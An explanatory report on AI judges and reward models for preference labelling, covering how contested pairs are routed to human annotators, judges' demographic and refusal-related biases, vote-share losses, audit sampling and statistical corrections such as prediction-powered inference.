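### What reward models and judges do with split pairs

Reward models often score a pair of answers as if annotators agreed on the better one, even when they disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, using one combined score per answer. The average gap between the two answers' rewards was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie.

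A small reward gap therefore did not help identify contested pairs. Its AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance, for the six ordinary reward models tested, including two large public ones. Training the models on every annotator's label instead of the combined label did not help. This matters for RLTHF's automatic flipping, which has no reliable way to tell a mistaken label from a minority preference.

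The AI judge in the study could declare a tie, but in MultiPref it named a winner on 73.8% of pairs where annotators disagreed, compared with 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether the model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

The same preference appeared in WildBench, a benchmark that uses AI judges. Of the 50 prompts that the researchers' model rated most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time. A developer who trains on such judgments adopts a policy on refusals that perhaps nobody chose.

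In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how judges arrive at different verdicts. They asked 21 judges to compare about 50,000 pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, then excluded two judges with severe position bias. When two of the remaining judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. The analysis left out comparisons where either judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which probably raises that figure.

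In one case, all 19 remaining judges found workout plan B more specific, and the 18 that gave consistent verdicts on insight found plan A more insightful. But eight judges preferred one plan and eleven the other. To estimate each judge's priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted the model

P(A wins) = sigmoid(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …),

where each d records which answer has more of an attribute and each w is that attribute's weight. Suppose one judge gives insight a weight of 1.2 and specificity 0.8. Its score for plan A is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so it prefers A with a probability of 60%. A judge with the two weights reversed prefers B just as often, although both see the same differences.

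The fitted weights varied a lot between judges but were stable for each judge across different halves of the data. One version of Google's Gemma model weighted instruction-following above correctness, while another weighted empathy above correctness. A verdict on a contested pair therefore depends on how the judge weights its criteria, which cannot be determined from the verdict alone.

Shared perceptions do not explain every case, because agreement was much lower on some of the attributes that matter most. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern. They agreed 92.8% of the time on attributes and 57.6% overall, but they rated only 21 cases, which the researchers had selected for disagreement.

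### Disagreement and ignorance

Collecting more labels reduces a judge's uncertainty about how people would split, but it doesn't reduce their disagreement. Statisticians call the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge epistemic and the uncertainty that comes from disagreement aleatoric.

Lail separates the two with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible division of opinion is. The regression sets how many votes the judge's prediction is worth, a number called its trust, and each human label adds one vote:

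estimated share for A = (trust × predicted share for A + human votes for A) / (trust + number of human votes).

For example, suppose the judge predicts a 55/45 split on two pairs, with a trust of 5. Nobody has labelled the first pair. On the second, 11 people have chosen A and 9 have chosen B, so the estimated share is (2.75 + 11) / 25, which is still 55%.

| | No human labels | 20 human labels |
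|---|---|---|
| Estimated share for A | 55% | 55% |
| Total evidence | 5 | 25 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 20 points | 10 points |
| Relative value of one more label | 19 | 1 |

The last row uses Lail's formula for the expected fall in squared error, which is proportional to 1 / (total evidence + 1)² when the estimated shares are equal. Ranking by total uncertainty misses this difference.

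Lail's main measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is highest when the labels are equally likely. The entropy of the estimated shares equals the disagreement expected among people plus the information that one more label would give about how they divide. Lail recommends ranking items by the second quantity and sending human annotators those where the judge's estimate of the split is most uncertain. A correctly predicted 55/45 split counts as no error, so a person has nothing to correct.

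The first test used 500 imaginary three-sided dice, because their true probabilities were known. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, received descriptions with different amounts of information and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Its stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. With no information about a die, its average confidence was 91 out of 100. With only the information that the die was weighted, the average was 0.4, though its predictions were about equally accurate. With a strong description, its predictions were almost exact but its confidence was 15.

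Lail's estimate of ignorance did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with the true disagreement. But the regression was also given how informative each description was, which a developer with real preference pairs would have to estimate. Total entropy had a correlation of 0.57 with the error, so the dice experiment did not show a clear advantage for Lail's estimate over total entropy in routing.

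The second test was the earlier comparison on sentence pairs from the ChaosNLI dataset. Error was measured as the total distance between the estimated and actual shares over the 311 sent items. Lail's method removed 15.0 units of error, total entropy removed 8.2 and random choice removed 8.3, so total entropy was no better than chance. Sending the items with the fewest labels did about as well as Lail's method, so the result supports counting labels more than it supports separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Lail's planned main comparison, which used the expected value of one more label, was inconclusive.

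Each item in the test also started with zero to ten human labels. In ordinary routing, every new pair has none, so "fewest labels first" cannot rank them. The ranking would then depend on the estimates of trust, which barely varied in this test. Lail says that a decisive test needs items that differ in how familiar they are to the judge, with many human labels for each, and that no public dataset has these.

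### Which routers send contested items to people

A router can also send contested items to people, the opposite of what the router in the 55/45 example does. Jung and colleagues' AI judges did this when they abstained on pairs that divided annotators more. Average agreement among annotators was about nine points lower on those pairs than on the ones the judges kept. The real difference is larger, because small panels exaggerate agreement. Even if people are evenly divided, the larger side among three annotators averages 75%. The abstentions were not related to simple features such as the difference in length between the answers.

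Nakamura and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models. They measured disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models that chose a given label. In the studies where people agreed more, the models' average disagreement was 0.075 on texts where the three people were unanimous and 0.250 on texts that split them. A value of 0.250 corresponds to about two dissenting models out of 13, and 0.075 corresponds to about one dissenting model on every second text.

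These findings are compatible with the AI judge having named winners on split pairs as often as on others, because a judge can name a winner while giving it only a 55% probability. But if the judge is confident on a contested pair, a confidence router keeps the judge's label, just as it keeps confidently wrong labels on hard items.

AURA would probably send contested pairs to people early, because it prioritizes pairs where the chance that one person agrees with the judge is close to 50%. If people split 55/45 on a pair, that chance is either 55% or 45%, depending on which side the judge picked. AURA then treats the one person's answer as fixed evidence when it estimates labels for similar pairs, so that person's taste could affect those labels too. This is an inference from the design, since the tests used coding, mathematics and factual questions and did not examine contested pairs separately.

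| Design | What happens to contested items | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gain rule aimed at the majority's choice | Keeps them if the judge matches the majority more often than one person does | Follows from the rule |
| Low confidence among simulated annotators | Sends more of them | Measured on chatbot pairs |
| Disagreement among several models | Sends more of them | Disagreement measured on political texts, routing inferred |
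| Small reward gap | Sends them about as often as other pairs | Reward gaps measured, routing inferred |
| AURA | Sends them early | Inferred |
| Estimated ignorance | Keeps them if the judge can predict the split | Intended, but not shown for preference pairs |

Some designers want people to handle contested items. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a facial expression recognition system that sends ambiguous faces to people and rejects unfamiliar images. Lail advises nearly the opposite. The system's two uncertainty scores overlapped. The score meant to detect disagreement identified disputed faces with an AUROC of 0.897, but the score meant to detect unfamiliar images identified them almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.861.

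*LLM Performance Predictors* treats missing context in a post as aleatoric uncertainty and gaps in the rules as epistemic uncertainty. But a reviewer might be able to find the missing context, while a gap in the rules may reflect a dispute about values. Developers should check what a router's uncertainty labels mean before using them to identify contested items.

### Whose views the judge reproduces

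If people stop labelling contested items, it matters whose views the AI judge reflects. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models on how polite, intimate or offensive people found short texts. It compared the probabilities each model assigned to five possible ratings with the ratings from different groups of annotators.

On average, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators, and almost equally close to those of men and women. For models trained to follow instructions, the gap between White and Black annotators was equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point on the five-point scale. The gaps shrank when the researchers matched the number of annotators in each group, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the models trained to follow instructions.

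Asking a model to answer as a member of a group often made its ratings match that group's less closely. Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were 0.052 above average on a scale from 0 to 1, but asking models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, but asking for a woman's view raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The researchers conclude that the models were following stereotypes. The models had at most 70 billion parameters and rated single English texts, so the size of the effect may differ for preference pairs and for the strongest judges.

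Other studies also find that models match some groups better than others, but not always the same groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that reward models consistently favour the opinions of some groups. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) finds mismatches across models and tasks, though on one dataset different models were closest to different groups. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models with people on what is legally reasonable, and finds that models rarely aligned strongly with one group on a single question. Small differences in the same direction could still add up over 25 questions, and a training set could likewise acquire a bias that no individual label shows.

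Sending contested items to people solves this problem only if the annotators resemble the people whose views the developer wants to represent. A small team of contractors may have a narrow range of views too.

### One verdict or a spread of views

If a developer needs one verdict per item, a single human label on a contested pair is close to a coin toss, and the money would correct more labels if spent on hard pairs. A company may also have good reasons to apply one policy consistently, for example on when to refuse. It should then write the policy down and measure whether the judge follows it, because asking one annotator at a time would produce an inconsistent policy.

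Even a developer who wants to know the spread of views might do better to ask an AI model. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, and compared their estimates with answers from at least 50 group members per comment. For women's judgments, a single AI estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

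Matching the accuracy of four people is a lower standard than it sounds. On a question that splits people 55/45, the share calculated from four people's answers has a standard error of 25 percentage points, so an AI estimate can match four people and still be far off. Asking the same model again changes the estimate little.

The models did worse on narrower groups and generally on smaller ones. People were better than most models at predicting how men and non-binary people would differ on particular comments. Letting a model reason before it answered sometimes made its estimate worse, because the model started applying its own definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say. This may be a problem for current judges, which often reason before giving a verdict.

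Amin and colleagues asked for a percentage, which a preference judge normally does not give. A model might correctly estimate that 55% of people prefer the detailed answer and still choose that answer on most pairs when asked for a verdict. Much of the harm in the 55/45 example comes from converting the estimate into a verdict.

Another reason to ask people is that, on high-stakes questions, the participation of those affected may matter more than the best statistical estimate, as Amin and colleagues accept. This is a reason to ask a properly chosen group and record its answers, but it gives little support to sending a contested pair to whichever annotator is available.

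### Several labels per contested item

The first remedy is to collect several human labels for each contested pair, but estimating how people split on a single pair is expensive. For a 55/45 split, the standard error of the estimated share is 22 percentage points with five labels, 10 with 25 labels and 5 with 100 labels. At $1.30 per label, 25 labels cost $32.50.

For training, a developer can often spread the labels across many pairs. In the example with 1,000 similar pairs, one label per pair estimates the average preference with a standard error of 1.6 points. Repeated labels are more useful for identifying contested pairs and for detecting differences that occur in only a few pairs.

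A cheap first stage that collects three human labels per pair makes many mistakes. Three people would agree unanimously on 26% of pairs where opinion is divided 55/45, so those pairs would look settled. They would also split on 27% of pairs where nine people in ten prefer the same answer. Disagreement among several AI judges could help to choose which pairs get more labels, although judges with shared biases will miss some of the pairs that need them. Before paying for more labels, the developer should ask people to explain their disagreements on a small sample, since clearer instructions may remove some of those disagreements.

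### Minimum human shares by topic

The second remedy is to have people label a minimum share of the pairs on each sensitive topic, whatever the router predicts. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 pairs are 55/45 pairs like those in the example, and the developer sends a random 20% of them to people. These 1,000 labels cost $1,300, and about 250 fewer labels match the majority, which lowers agreement across the whole dataset by 0.25 percentage points.

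Simply mixing the human labels in with the judge's would lower the fitted reward gap only from 1.39 to 1.10, because the detailed answer would win 3,200 of the judge's 4,000 labels and 550 of the 1,000 human ones. To get close to 0.20, the developer would need a correction like the one in debiased DPO. The same human labels can serve as an audit sample for that correction, because every pair on the topic had a known chance of going to a person.

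Disagreements about length and format occur in every topic, so topic is a poor guide to them. A developer could also set minimum shares for types of difference between answers, such as long versus short or complying versus refusing. The rule should specify who labels the pairs and how many they see. None of the studies here tested such minimum shares.

### Storing vote shares

The third remedy is to store the share of people who chose each answer, instead of a verdict. If the share for A is s, the reward model can minimise

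−s × log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − s) × log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A)).

For s = 0.55, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.20, but with only the verdict "A", it keeps falling as the gap grows. The shares can come from people or from a model's estimates. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, a 2025 paper, argues for checking both whether the estimated shares are close to the real ones and whether the model is more uncertain about items that divide people more.

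Vote shares still leave out how strongly people feel. A gap near zero can mean nobody cares which answer wins or two groups strongly prefer opposite answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict an average and a variance for each answer's reward. A reward difference below 0.5 points counts as a tie, and one of at least 1.5 counts as a strong preference. If the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people will call the pair a tie. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% strong preferences, split equally between the two answers.

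These models predicted which answer people preferred about as accurately as ordinary reward models did. They were better at finding pairs on which people were strongly split, with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A version that predicted the full distribution of scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These results are good enough to help choose which pairs people should examine, but too weak to decide automatically which pairs are contested.

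Even if a reward model represents the split correctly, the language model trained with it may not reproduce that split. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and no others are available, the best policy chooses A with probability sigmoid(gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, a gap of 0.20 gives A a 55% chance. With β = 0.1, the same gap gives A an 88% chance, and the judge's gap of 1.39 gives it almost 100%. Vote shares therefore preserve the minority's view in the data, but the developer must still decide how the model should treat it.

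One option is to use human labels to set a judge's priorities. Cao and colleagues kept the judges' comparisons on each attribute and fitted new attribute weights to reference labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on new pairs. On the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256. They fitted one set of weights per dataset, but a developer could try fitting separate weights for groups with different preferences.

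## Checking the labels that no person saw

A router that sends only doubtful pairs to people provides no evidence about the judge's accuracy on the rest. Suppose a judge labels 12,000 pairs and the router sends 2,000 of them to people, who disagree with the judge on 800. The developer learns that the judge does badly on doubtful pairs, but still doesn't know whether 1% or 15% of the 10,000 labels the router kept are wrong.

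Retraining the router on the pairs it sent to humans can make this worse. If the router overestimates the judge's accuracy on some kind of pair, it stops sending those pairs to humans, so no later label can reveal the mistake. An underestimate gets corrected, because the router sends more of those pairs and learns from the human labels. A small sample can produce an overestimate by chance. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of legal questions and the first training sample contains ten of them. There is an 11% chance that the judge got all ten right, and the router may then leave every later legal question to the judge.

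The remedy is an audit sample: the developer draws some kept items at random, with a known probability, and has people label them.

### What 400 audit labels can show

Suppose people label 400 of the 10,000 kept pairs and disagree with the judge on 36. The estimated disagreement rate is 9%, with a 95% margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, so people would probably reject between 620 and 1,180 of the kept labels. At $1.30 per label, the audit costs $520.

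The same audit gives very imprecise estimates for small groups. A group that makes up 5% of the kept pairs gets about 20 audit labels. If people disagree with the judge on five of them, the estimated disagreement rate is 25%, plus or minus 19 points. Small groups that matter therefore need their own quota of audit labels. With 100 labels from this group, the margin would shrink to about 8 points.

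With a quota, the developer also has to weight each group by its real size when calculating the overall disagreement rate. Suppose people disagree on 25 of the 100 pairs from the small group and on 31 of 380 pairs from the rest. Pooling all the audit labels gives 56 / 480, or 11.7%. The weighted rate is 0.05 × 25% + 0.95 × 8.2%, or 9.0%.

A disagreement can be the annotator's mistake rather than the judge's. If annotators are wrong on a share h of the pairs, independently of the judge, and the two disagree on a share d, the judge's error rate is (d − h) / (1 − 2h). With 9% disagreement and 5% human error, the judge is wrong on about 4.4% of the kept pairs. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, people were less accurate than the AI on kept items, so an audit there would have found more human mistakes than AI ones. Having better-qualified people review the 36 disagreements would show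 which mistakes were the judge's at little cost, but it would miss pairs where the judge and the annotator made the same mistake.

An audit also goes out of date when the prompts, the answers or the judge change. Netflix, which uses a judge to check explanations of its recommendations, appears to run a weekly human review, according to a newsletter from ethical.institute. With 400 labels a week, a developer would detect a rise in disagreement from 9% to 15% about three times in four, but a rise to 12% only about one time in four.

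### Weighting each human label by its probability

Sent pairs and audited pairs had different chances of reaching a person, so the developer can't simply pool them. People disagreed with the judge on 836 of the 2,400 pairs they labelled, or 35%, which greatly overstates the rate for the whole dataset. Each of the 400 audited pairs had a 4% chance of selection, so it represents 25 kept pairs. The 800 disagreements among sent pairs therefore count once each, and the 36 among audited pairs count 25 times each. The estimated total is 800 + 36 × 25 = 1,700 disagreements, or 14% of all 12,000 pairs.

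The same weights extend the debiased DPO loss to items with different chances of reaching a person. Let π_i be the probability that item i gets a human label, and let s_i be 1 if it gets one and 0 otherwise. The corrected loss is

average over all items of [loss(AI label) + (s_i / π_i) × (loss(human label) − loss(AI label))].

Since s_i is 1 with probability π_i, s_i / π_i averages 1. So on average, the two AI terms cancel and each item contributes its loss under the human label. This holds however bad the judge is, as long as the selection doesn't depend on the human label.

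The argument fails for the items that a hard threshold router keeps for the AI judge. Their π_i is zero, so s_i is always zero and they always contribute their AI loss. Sending a random 4% of these items to human annotators solves the problem. Items the router already sends to humans have π_i = 1, so their human labels replace the AI labels. Each audited item has π_i = 0.04, so it counts 25 times.

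*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same correction to estimate human ratings. The developer sets the probability that a person rates each item, whereas researchers in most missing-data problems have to guess why answers are missing. The estimate therefore stays valid even when the AI ratings predict the human ones poorly.

The developer should also set a minimum probability of selection, because an item with a 0.1% chance counts 1,000 times if it is selected, and so does any mistake the annotator makes on it. Lin and colleagues' failed run on car models is an example of this problem.

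### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference. It combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels to estimate a quantity such as an average. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, give its tuned form, which for an average is

estimate = human average + λ × (AI average on all items − AI average on the human-labelled items).

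Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new model's answers to an old one's. The judge prefers the new model in 62% of 10,000 comparisons. On a random 400 of them, the judge prefers it in 63% and people prefer it in 55%. The estimate, in percent, is 55 + λ(62 − 63). Setting λ = 1 gives 54%, while λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts and gives 55%. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, and the best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's.

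With plenty of AI labels and the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

σ² × (1 − ρ²) / n,

where σ² is the variance of the human labels, n is their number and ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels. If each model wins about half the time and the judge's errors are equally common in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The table shows how many human labels the method then needs to match the precision of 400 human labels without a judge:

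| Agreement between judge and people | ρ² | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 336 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 256 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 144 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 76 |

At the 70% to 80% agreement rates common for preference labels, using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by only a sixth to a third.

### How many human reviews

The number of AI labels matters too. Kim gives a formula for planning a study. If n* human labels would be enough without a judge, and the judge labels N items, the number of human labels needed is

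n = N × (1 − R²) / (N / n* − R²),

where R² is an estimate of ρ² from a pilot study. For a target of 200 and an R² of 0.7, a developer needs 93 human labels with 400 AI labels and 65 with 2,000. However many AI labels the developer adds, the number never falls below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 in this case.

With a weak judge, more AI labels hardly help. For a target of 100 and an R² of 0.1, doubling the AI labels from 200 to 400 reduces the human labels needed from 95 to 92. With an R² of 0.8, it reduces them from 33 to 25. An R² of 0.7 is optimistic for preference pairs, because in a close contest it requires the judge to agree with human annotators about 92% of the time.

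Kim then lets the sampling rate differ between groups. In an example with two groups of 500 items, the judge has an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The smallest valid design needs 94 human labels, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Kim compares this with another valid design that needs 195, but that design takes most of its labels from the group where the judge is reliable. Sampling both groups at the same rate is a fairer baseline and would need about 101 labels, so varying the rate saves about 7%. The largest saving Kim reports over equal rates is 12.9%, for groups with R² values of 0.8 and 0.1. All these figures come from the formulas, not from tests on real ratings.

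### Where to spend the labels

Ye and colleagues divide a budget among many tasks, each with its own average to estimate. For a budget B, the best number of human labels for task q is

n_q = B × sqrt(w_q × A_q / c_q) / (sum over all tasks of sqrt(w × A × c)),

where w is the task's importance, c is the cost of one label and A is the variance left after the best use of the AI prediction. If two tasks matter equally and cost the same, but one has four times as much remaining variance, it gets twice as many labels. A task whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many.

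The rule follows from how much the next label reduces the weighted error, which is about w_q × A_q / n_q² for task q. A developer should keep buying labels for the task where this reduction per dollar is largest. At the best allocation, the reduction per dollar is the same for every task.

A is unknown before labeling starts, so Ye and colleagues estimate it as labels come in and choose the next task using the highest value of A that is still plausible given the data. This keeps them from neglecting a task because its first few labels happened to match the AI's.

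In a simulation with 2,000 labels, this method's expected error was 3.4% higher than that of the ideal allocation, while an equal split's was 36.4% higher. Across the simulations, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels than the equal split to reach the same accuracy.

The saving was much smaller on real data. The researchers used 68 questions from a survey of more than 2,000 people, and a language model predicted each person's answers from their profile. The method saved up to 4.5% of the human labels compared with an equal split that also used the AI predictions, and up to 6.9% compared with an equal split without them. The hardest question had ten times as much remaining variance as the easiest, but the best number of labels grows with the square root of that variance, so the hardest question needed only about three times as many. An equal split was therefore already close to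 the best allocation.

A developer auditing preference labels therefore loses little by auditing all ordinary topics at the same rate. Unequal rates are more useful when labels differ greatly in price or importance, as they might between casual chat and medical questions.

*Labels or Preferences?* is about choosing between two kinds of human answer. Two AI models each predict a score for an item. A person can either say which prediction is closer to the true score, at a cost of 1, or give the true score at a higher cost. The method randomly assigns each item to a comparison, a true score or no human label, with probabilities chosen to make the final estimate as precise as possible.

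Some true scores are always necessary. If the true score is 3 and the models guess 8 and 9, a person will say that 8 is closer, but that answer doesn't show that both guesses are far too high. Comparisons cost less than true scores, but they are worth buying only when they provide enough information for the price.

The researchers tested the method on the Stanford Politeness Corpus, a set of online requests that people had rated for politeness. They estimated how politeness relates to hedging words, such as "perhaps", more precisely than the baseline strategies did. But a program simulated the comparisons by checking which AI score was closer to the human rating, so the test doesn't show how well real people make such comparisons.

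### A limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the savings are often small even with the best possible correction. They consider a model whose answers are each right or wrong, a judge that gives a verdict on each answer, and people who check a random sample. If the judge is correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model, then ρ² is at most 0.5, and no unbiased method can save more than half of the human labels, however many AI verdicts it uses.

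High agreement isn't enough to make a judge useful, because raw agreement can overstate how good the judge is. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that marks every answer as right agrees with the truth 90% of the time but doesn't help estimate the model's accuracy.

Uncorrected verdicts can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Two models also get those 80 right, and one gets five more right while the other gets 15 more. The judge marks an answer correct only if it matches the judge's own, so the model with 85 right answers scores 95 and the model with 95 right answers scores 85.

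Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest share of labels a judge could save on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the savings never exceeded half the labels, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead increased the savings, but they stayed below half when the evaluated model was about as good as the judge or better.

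The limit doesn't apply when the judge is much better than the model it evaluates. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three-quarters of the labels. The limit also doesn't apply to close contests between two models, where each wins about half the time and a good judge agrees with people much more than half the time.

It does apply when a developer uses a second judge to help audit the first. Suppose the first judge is right on 91% of the kept pairs and the second is no more accurate. Checking where they disagree can then make 200 audit labels at most as informative as 400. If the judges make the same mistakes, as JEV and GPT-6 Astra appeared to do on JEV's most confident labels, checking their disagreements barely reduces the number of audit labels needed.

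Dorner and colleagues point out that discarding low-confidence items can still bias a comparison between models if the judge abstains more often on one model's answers. A developer who measures quality only on the items that were kept has the same problem, because the router removed the difficult ones.

### Testing whether a judge can replace annotators

An audit gives an error rate but doesn't say what rate is acceptable. One option is to set a target, as the methods with threshold guarantees do. Another is to ask whether the judge does as well as the annotators it would replace. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this question into a statistical test:

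1. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 items.
2. The developer leaves out one annotator and checks, for each item, how many of the others agree with that annotator and how many agree with the judge.
3. The developer counts the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
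4. The annotator's share is reduced by an allowance for the higher cost of human labels: 0.10 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.20 for experts.
5. The judge beats the annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's reduced share, after a correction for running several tests.
6. The developer repeats this for each annotator. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

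For example, suppose that out of 100 items, the judge does at least as well as a crowdworker on 85, and the crowdworker does at least as well as the judge on 80. The judge's five-point lead is too small to be significant. The 10-point allowance raises the lead to 15 points, which is significant, so the judge beats this annotator. With experts and a large sample, a judge can pass even if it scores almost 20 points lower than they do on this measure.

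Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one combination of model and prompt passed the test. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset most like preference labelling, where GPT-4o failed despite matching the experts' majority choice on 68% of items. Disagreement among annotators makes the test harder to pass, and the models are now old, so current judges might do better. The result still shows that success on other tasks doesn't guarantee success on preference pairs.

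The test also requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is rare in preference data, where a large pool of annotators may each label a few pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, replaces one with the judge's label and measures how agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if the increase in disagreement is reliably below 10%. If agreement among people is 0.40 on a chance-corrected scale, their disagreement is 0.60, so agreement with the judge included must stay above 0.34.

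In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). When each judge used the best of several prompts, they passed in 95, though choosing that prompt from the test results makes passing easier. About 100 items were often enough.

Neither test protects minority views by default. Under Calderon and colleagues' test, a judge scores best by always giving the majority's choice. Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass their test while failing to match a smaller group of annotators, and suggest running it separately for each group. They also advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then too little consensus for the judge to reproduce. For topics with such low agreement, it is better to require a minimum share of human labels.

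Kim objects to approving a judge permanently after it passes any test of this kind once. Developers often discard the human labels once a judge has passed, although those labels could still correct the judge's results. Agreement can also vary widely within one dataset. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects.

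With a router, the developer should draw the test items from the pairs kept for the judge, since those are the only ones where the judge replaces people. A judge that fails on the whole dataset might still pass on the kept pairs. At $1.30 per label, three labels on each of 100 kept pairs cost $390, and these labels can also count towards the audit.

### Estimating an average and training a reward model

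An average is a single number, so 400 labels can correct it fairly well, but a reward model has to learn which answer is better for many kinds of pair. If the 400 audit labels cover 40 kinds equally, each kind gets ten, and a 9% disagreement rate estimated from ten labels has a standard error of 9 points. The audit may show that about 900 kept labels are wrong, but it identifies only 36 of them.

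The weighted correction can still help in training. Xia and colleagues proved a bound on how much quality is lost by training with their version of it. The part of the bound that comes from having few human labels depends on the judge's rate of disagreement with people divided by the number of human labels, so halving the disagreement rate halves the number of human labels needed to keep that part the same. Pham and colleagues found that their correction gave the largest improvement over uncorrected AI labels when those labels were furthest from human preferences.

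The evidence for text is indirect. Xia and colleagues gave their judges deliberate biases, such as a preference for longer summaries, so the judges agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. For summaries and dialogue, the "human" labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5. The tests show that the correction can move a model towards a chosen set of preferences, but not how well it works with ordinary annotators or a strong judge.

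Noise is the main difficulty. Each training step uses a small batch of pairs, and an unbiased correction relies on the few human labels in it. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, showed that adding AI labels can't reduce this noise below a floor of S / n, where n is the number of human labels in the batch and S measures how much the human-label training signal varies after using the AI labels to predict it. They therefore apply only part of the correction. If a is the part applied, B is the judge's bias and there are plenty of AI labels, the expected squared error of a training step is

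(1 − a)² × B² + a² × S / n.

The error is lowest when a = B² / (B² + S / n). Suppose B² is 1 and S is 10. With ten human labels per batch, the best value of a is 0.5, and the error is half that of the full correction. With 90 human labels, the best value is 0.9. Frankel and colleagues adjust a automatically during training. For both reward models and DPO, they report better results than with unbiased corrections.

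This partial correction leaves some of the judge's bias in the model, which may be a worthwhile compromise when human labels are scarce and the judge is fairly accurate. It would be a poor choice for an audit, which aims to measure that bias. Frankel and colleagues also describe a variant in which the remaining bias shrinks towards zero as training continues.

Auditing is an expensive way to fix labels. The 400 audit labels in the example change 36 labels for $520, or about $14 each, and some of those changes replace a right label with a wrong one. In the invented example from the budget section, spending the same money on 400 human labels for hard pairs would add an expected 80 correct labels. But an audit can also help identify which pairs to send to people next. If a larger audit confirms that people disagree with the judge on 25% of the small group, having people label all 500 pairs in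 that group would cost $650 and change about 125 labels, or roughly $5 each.
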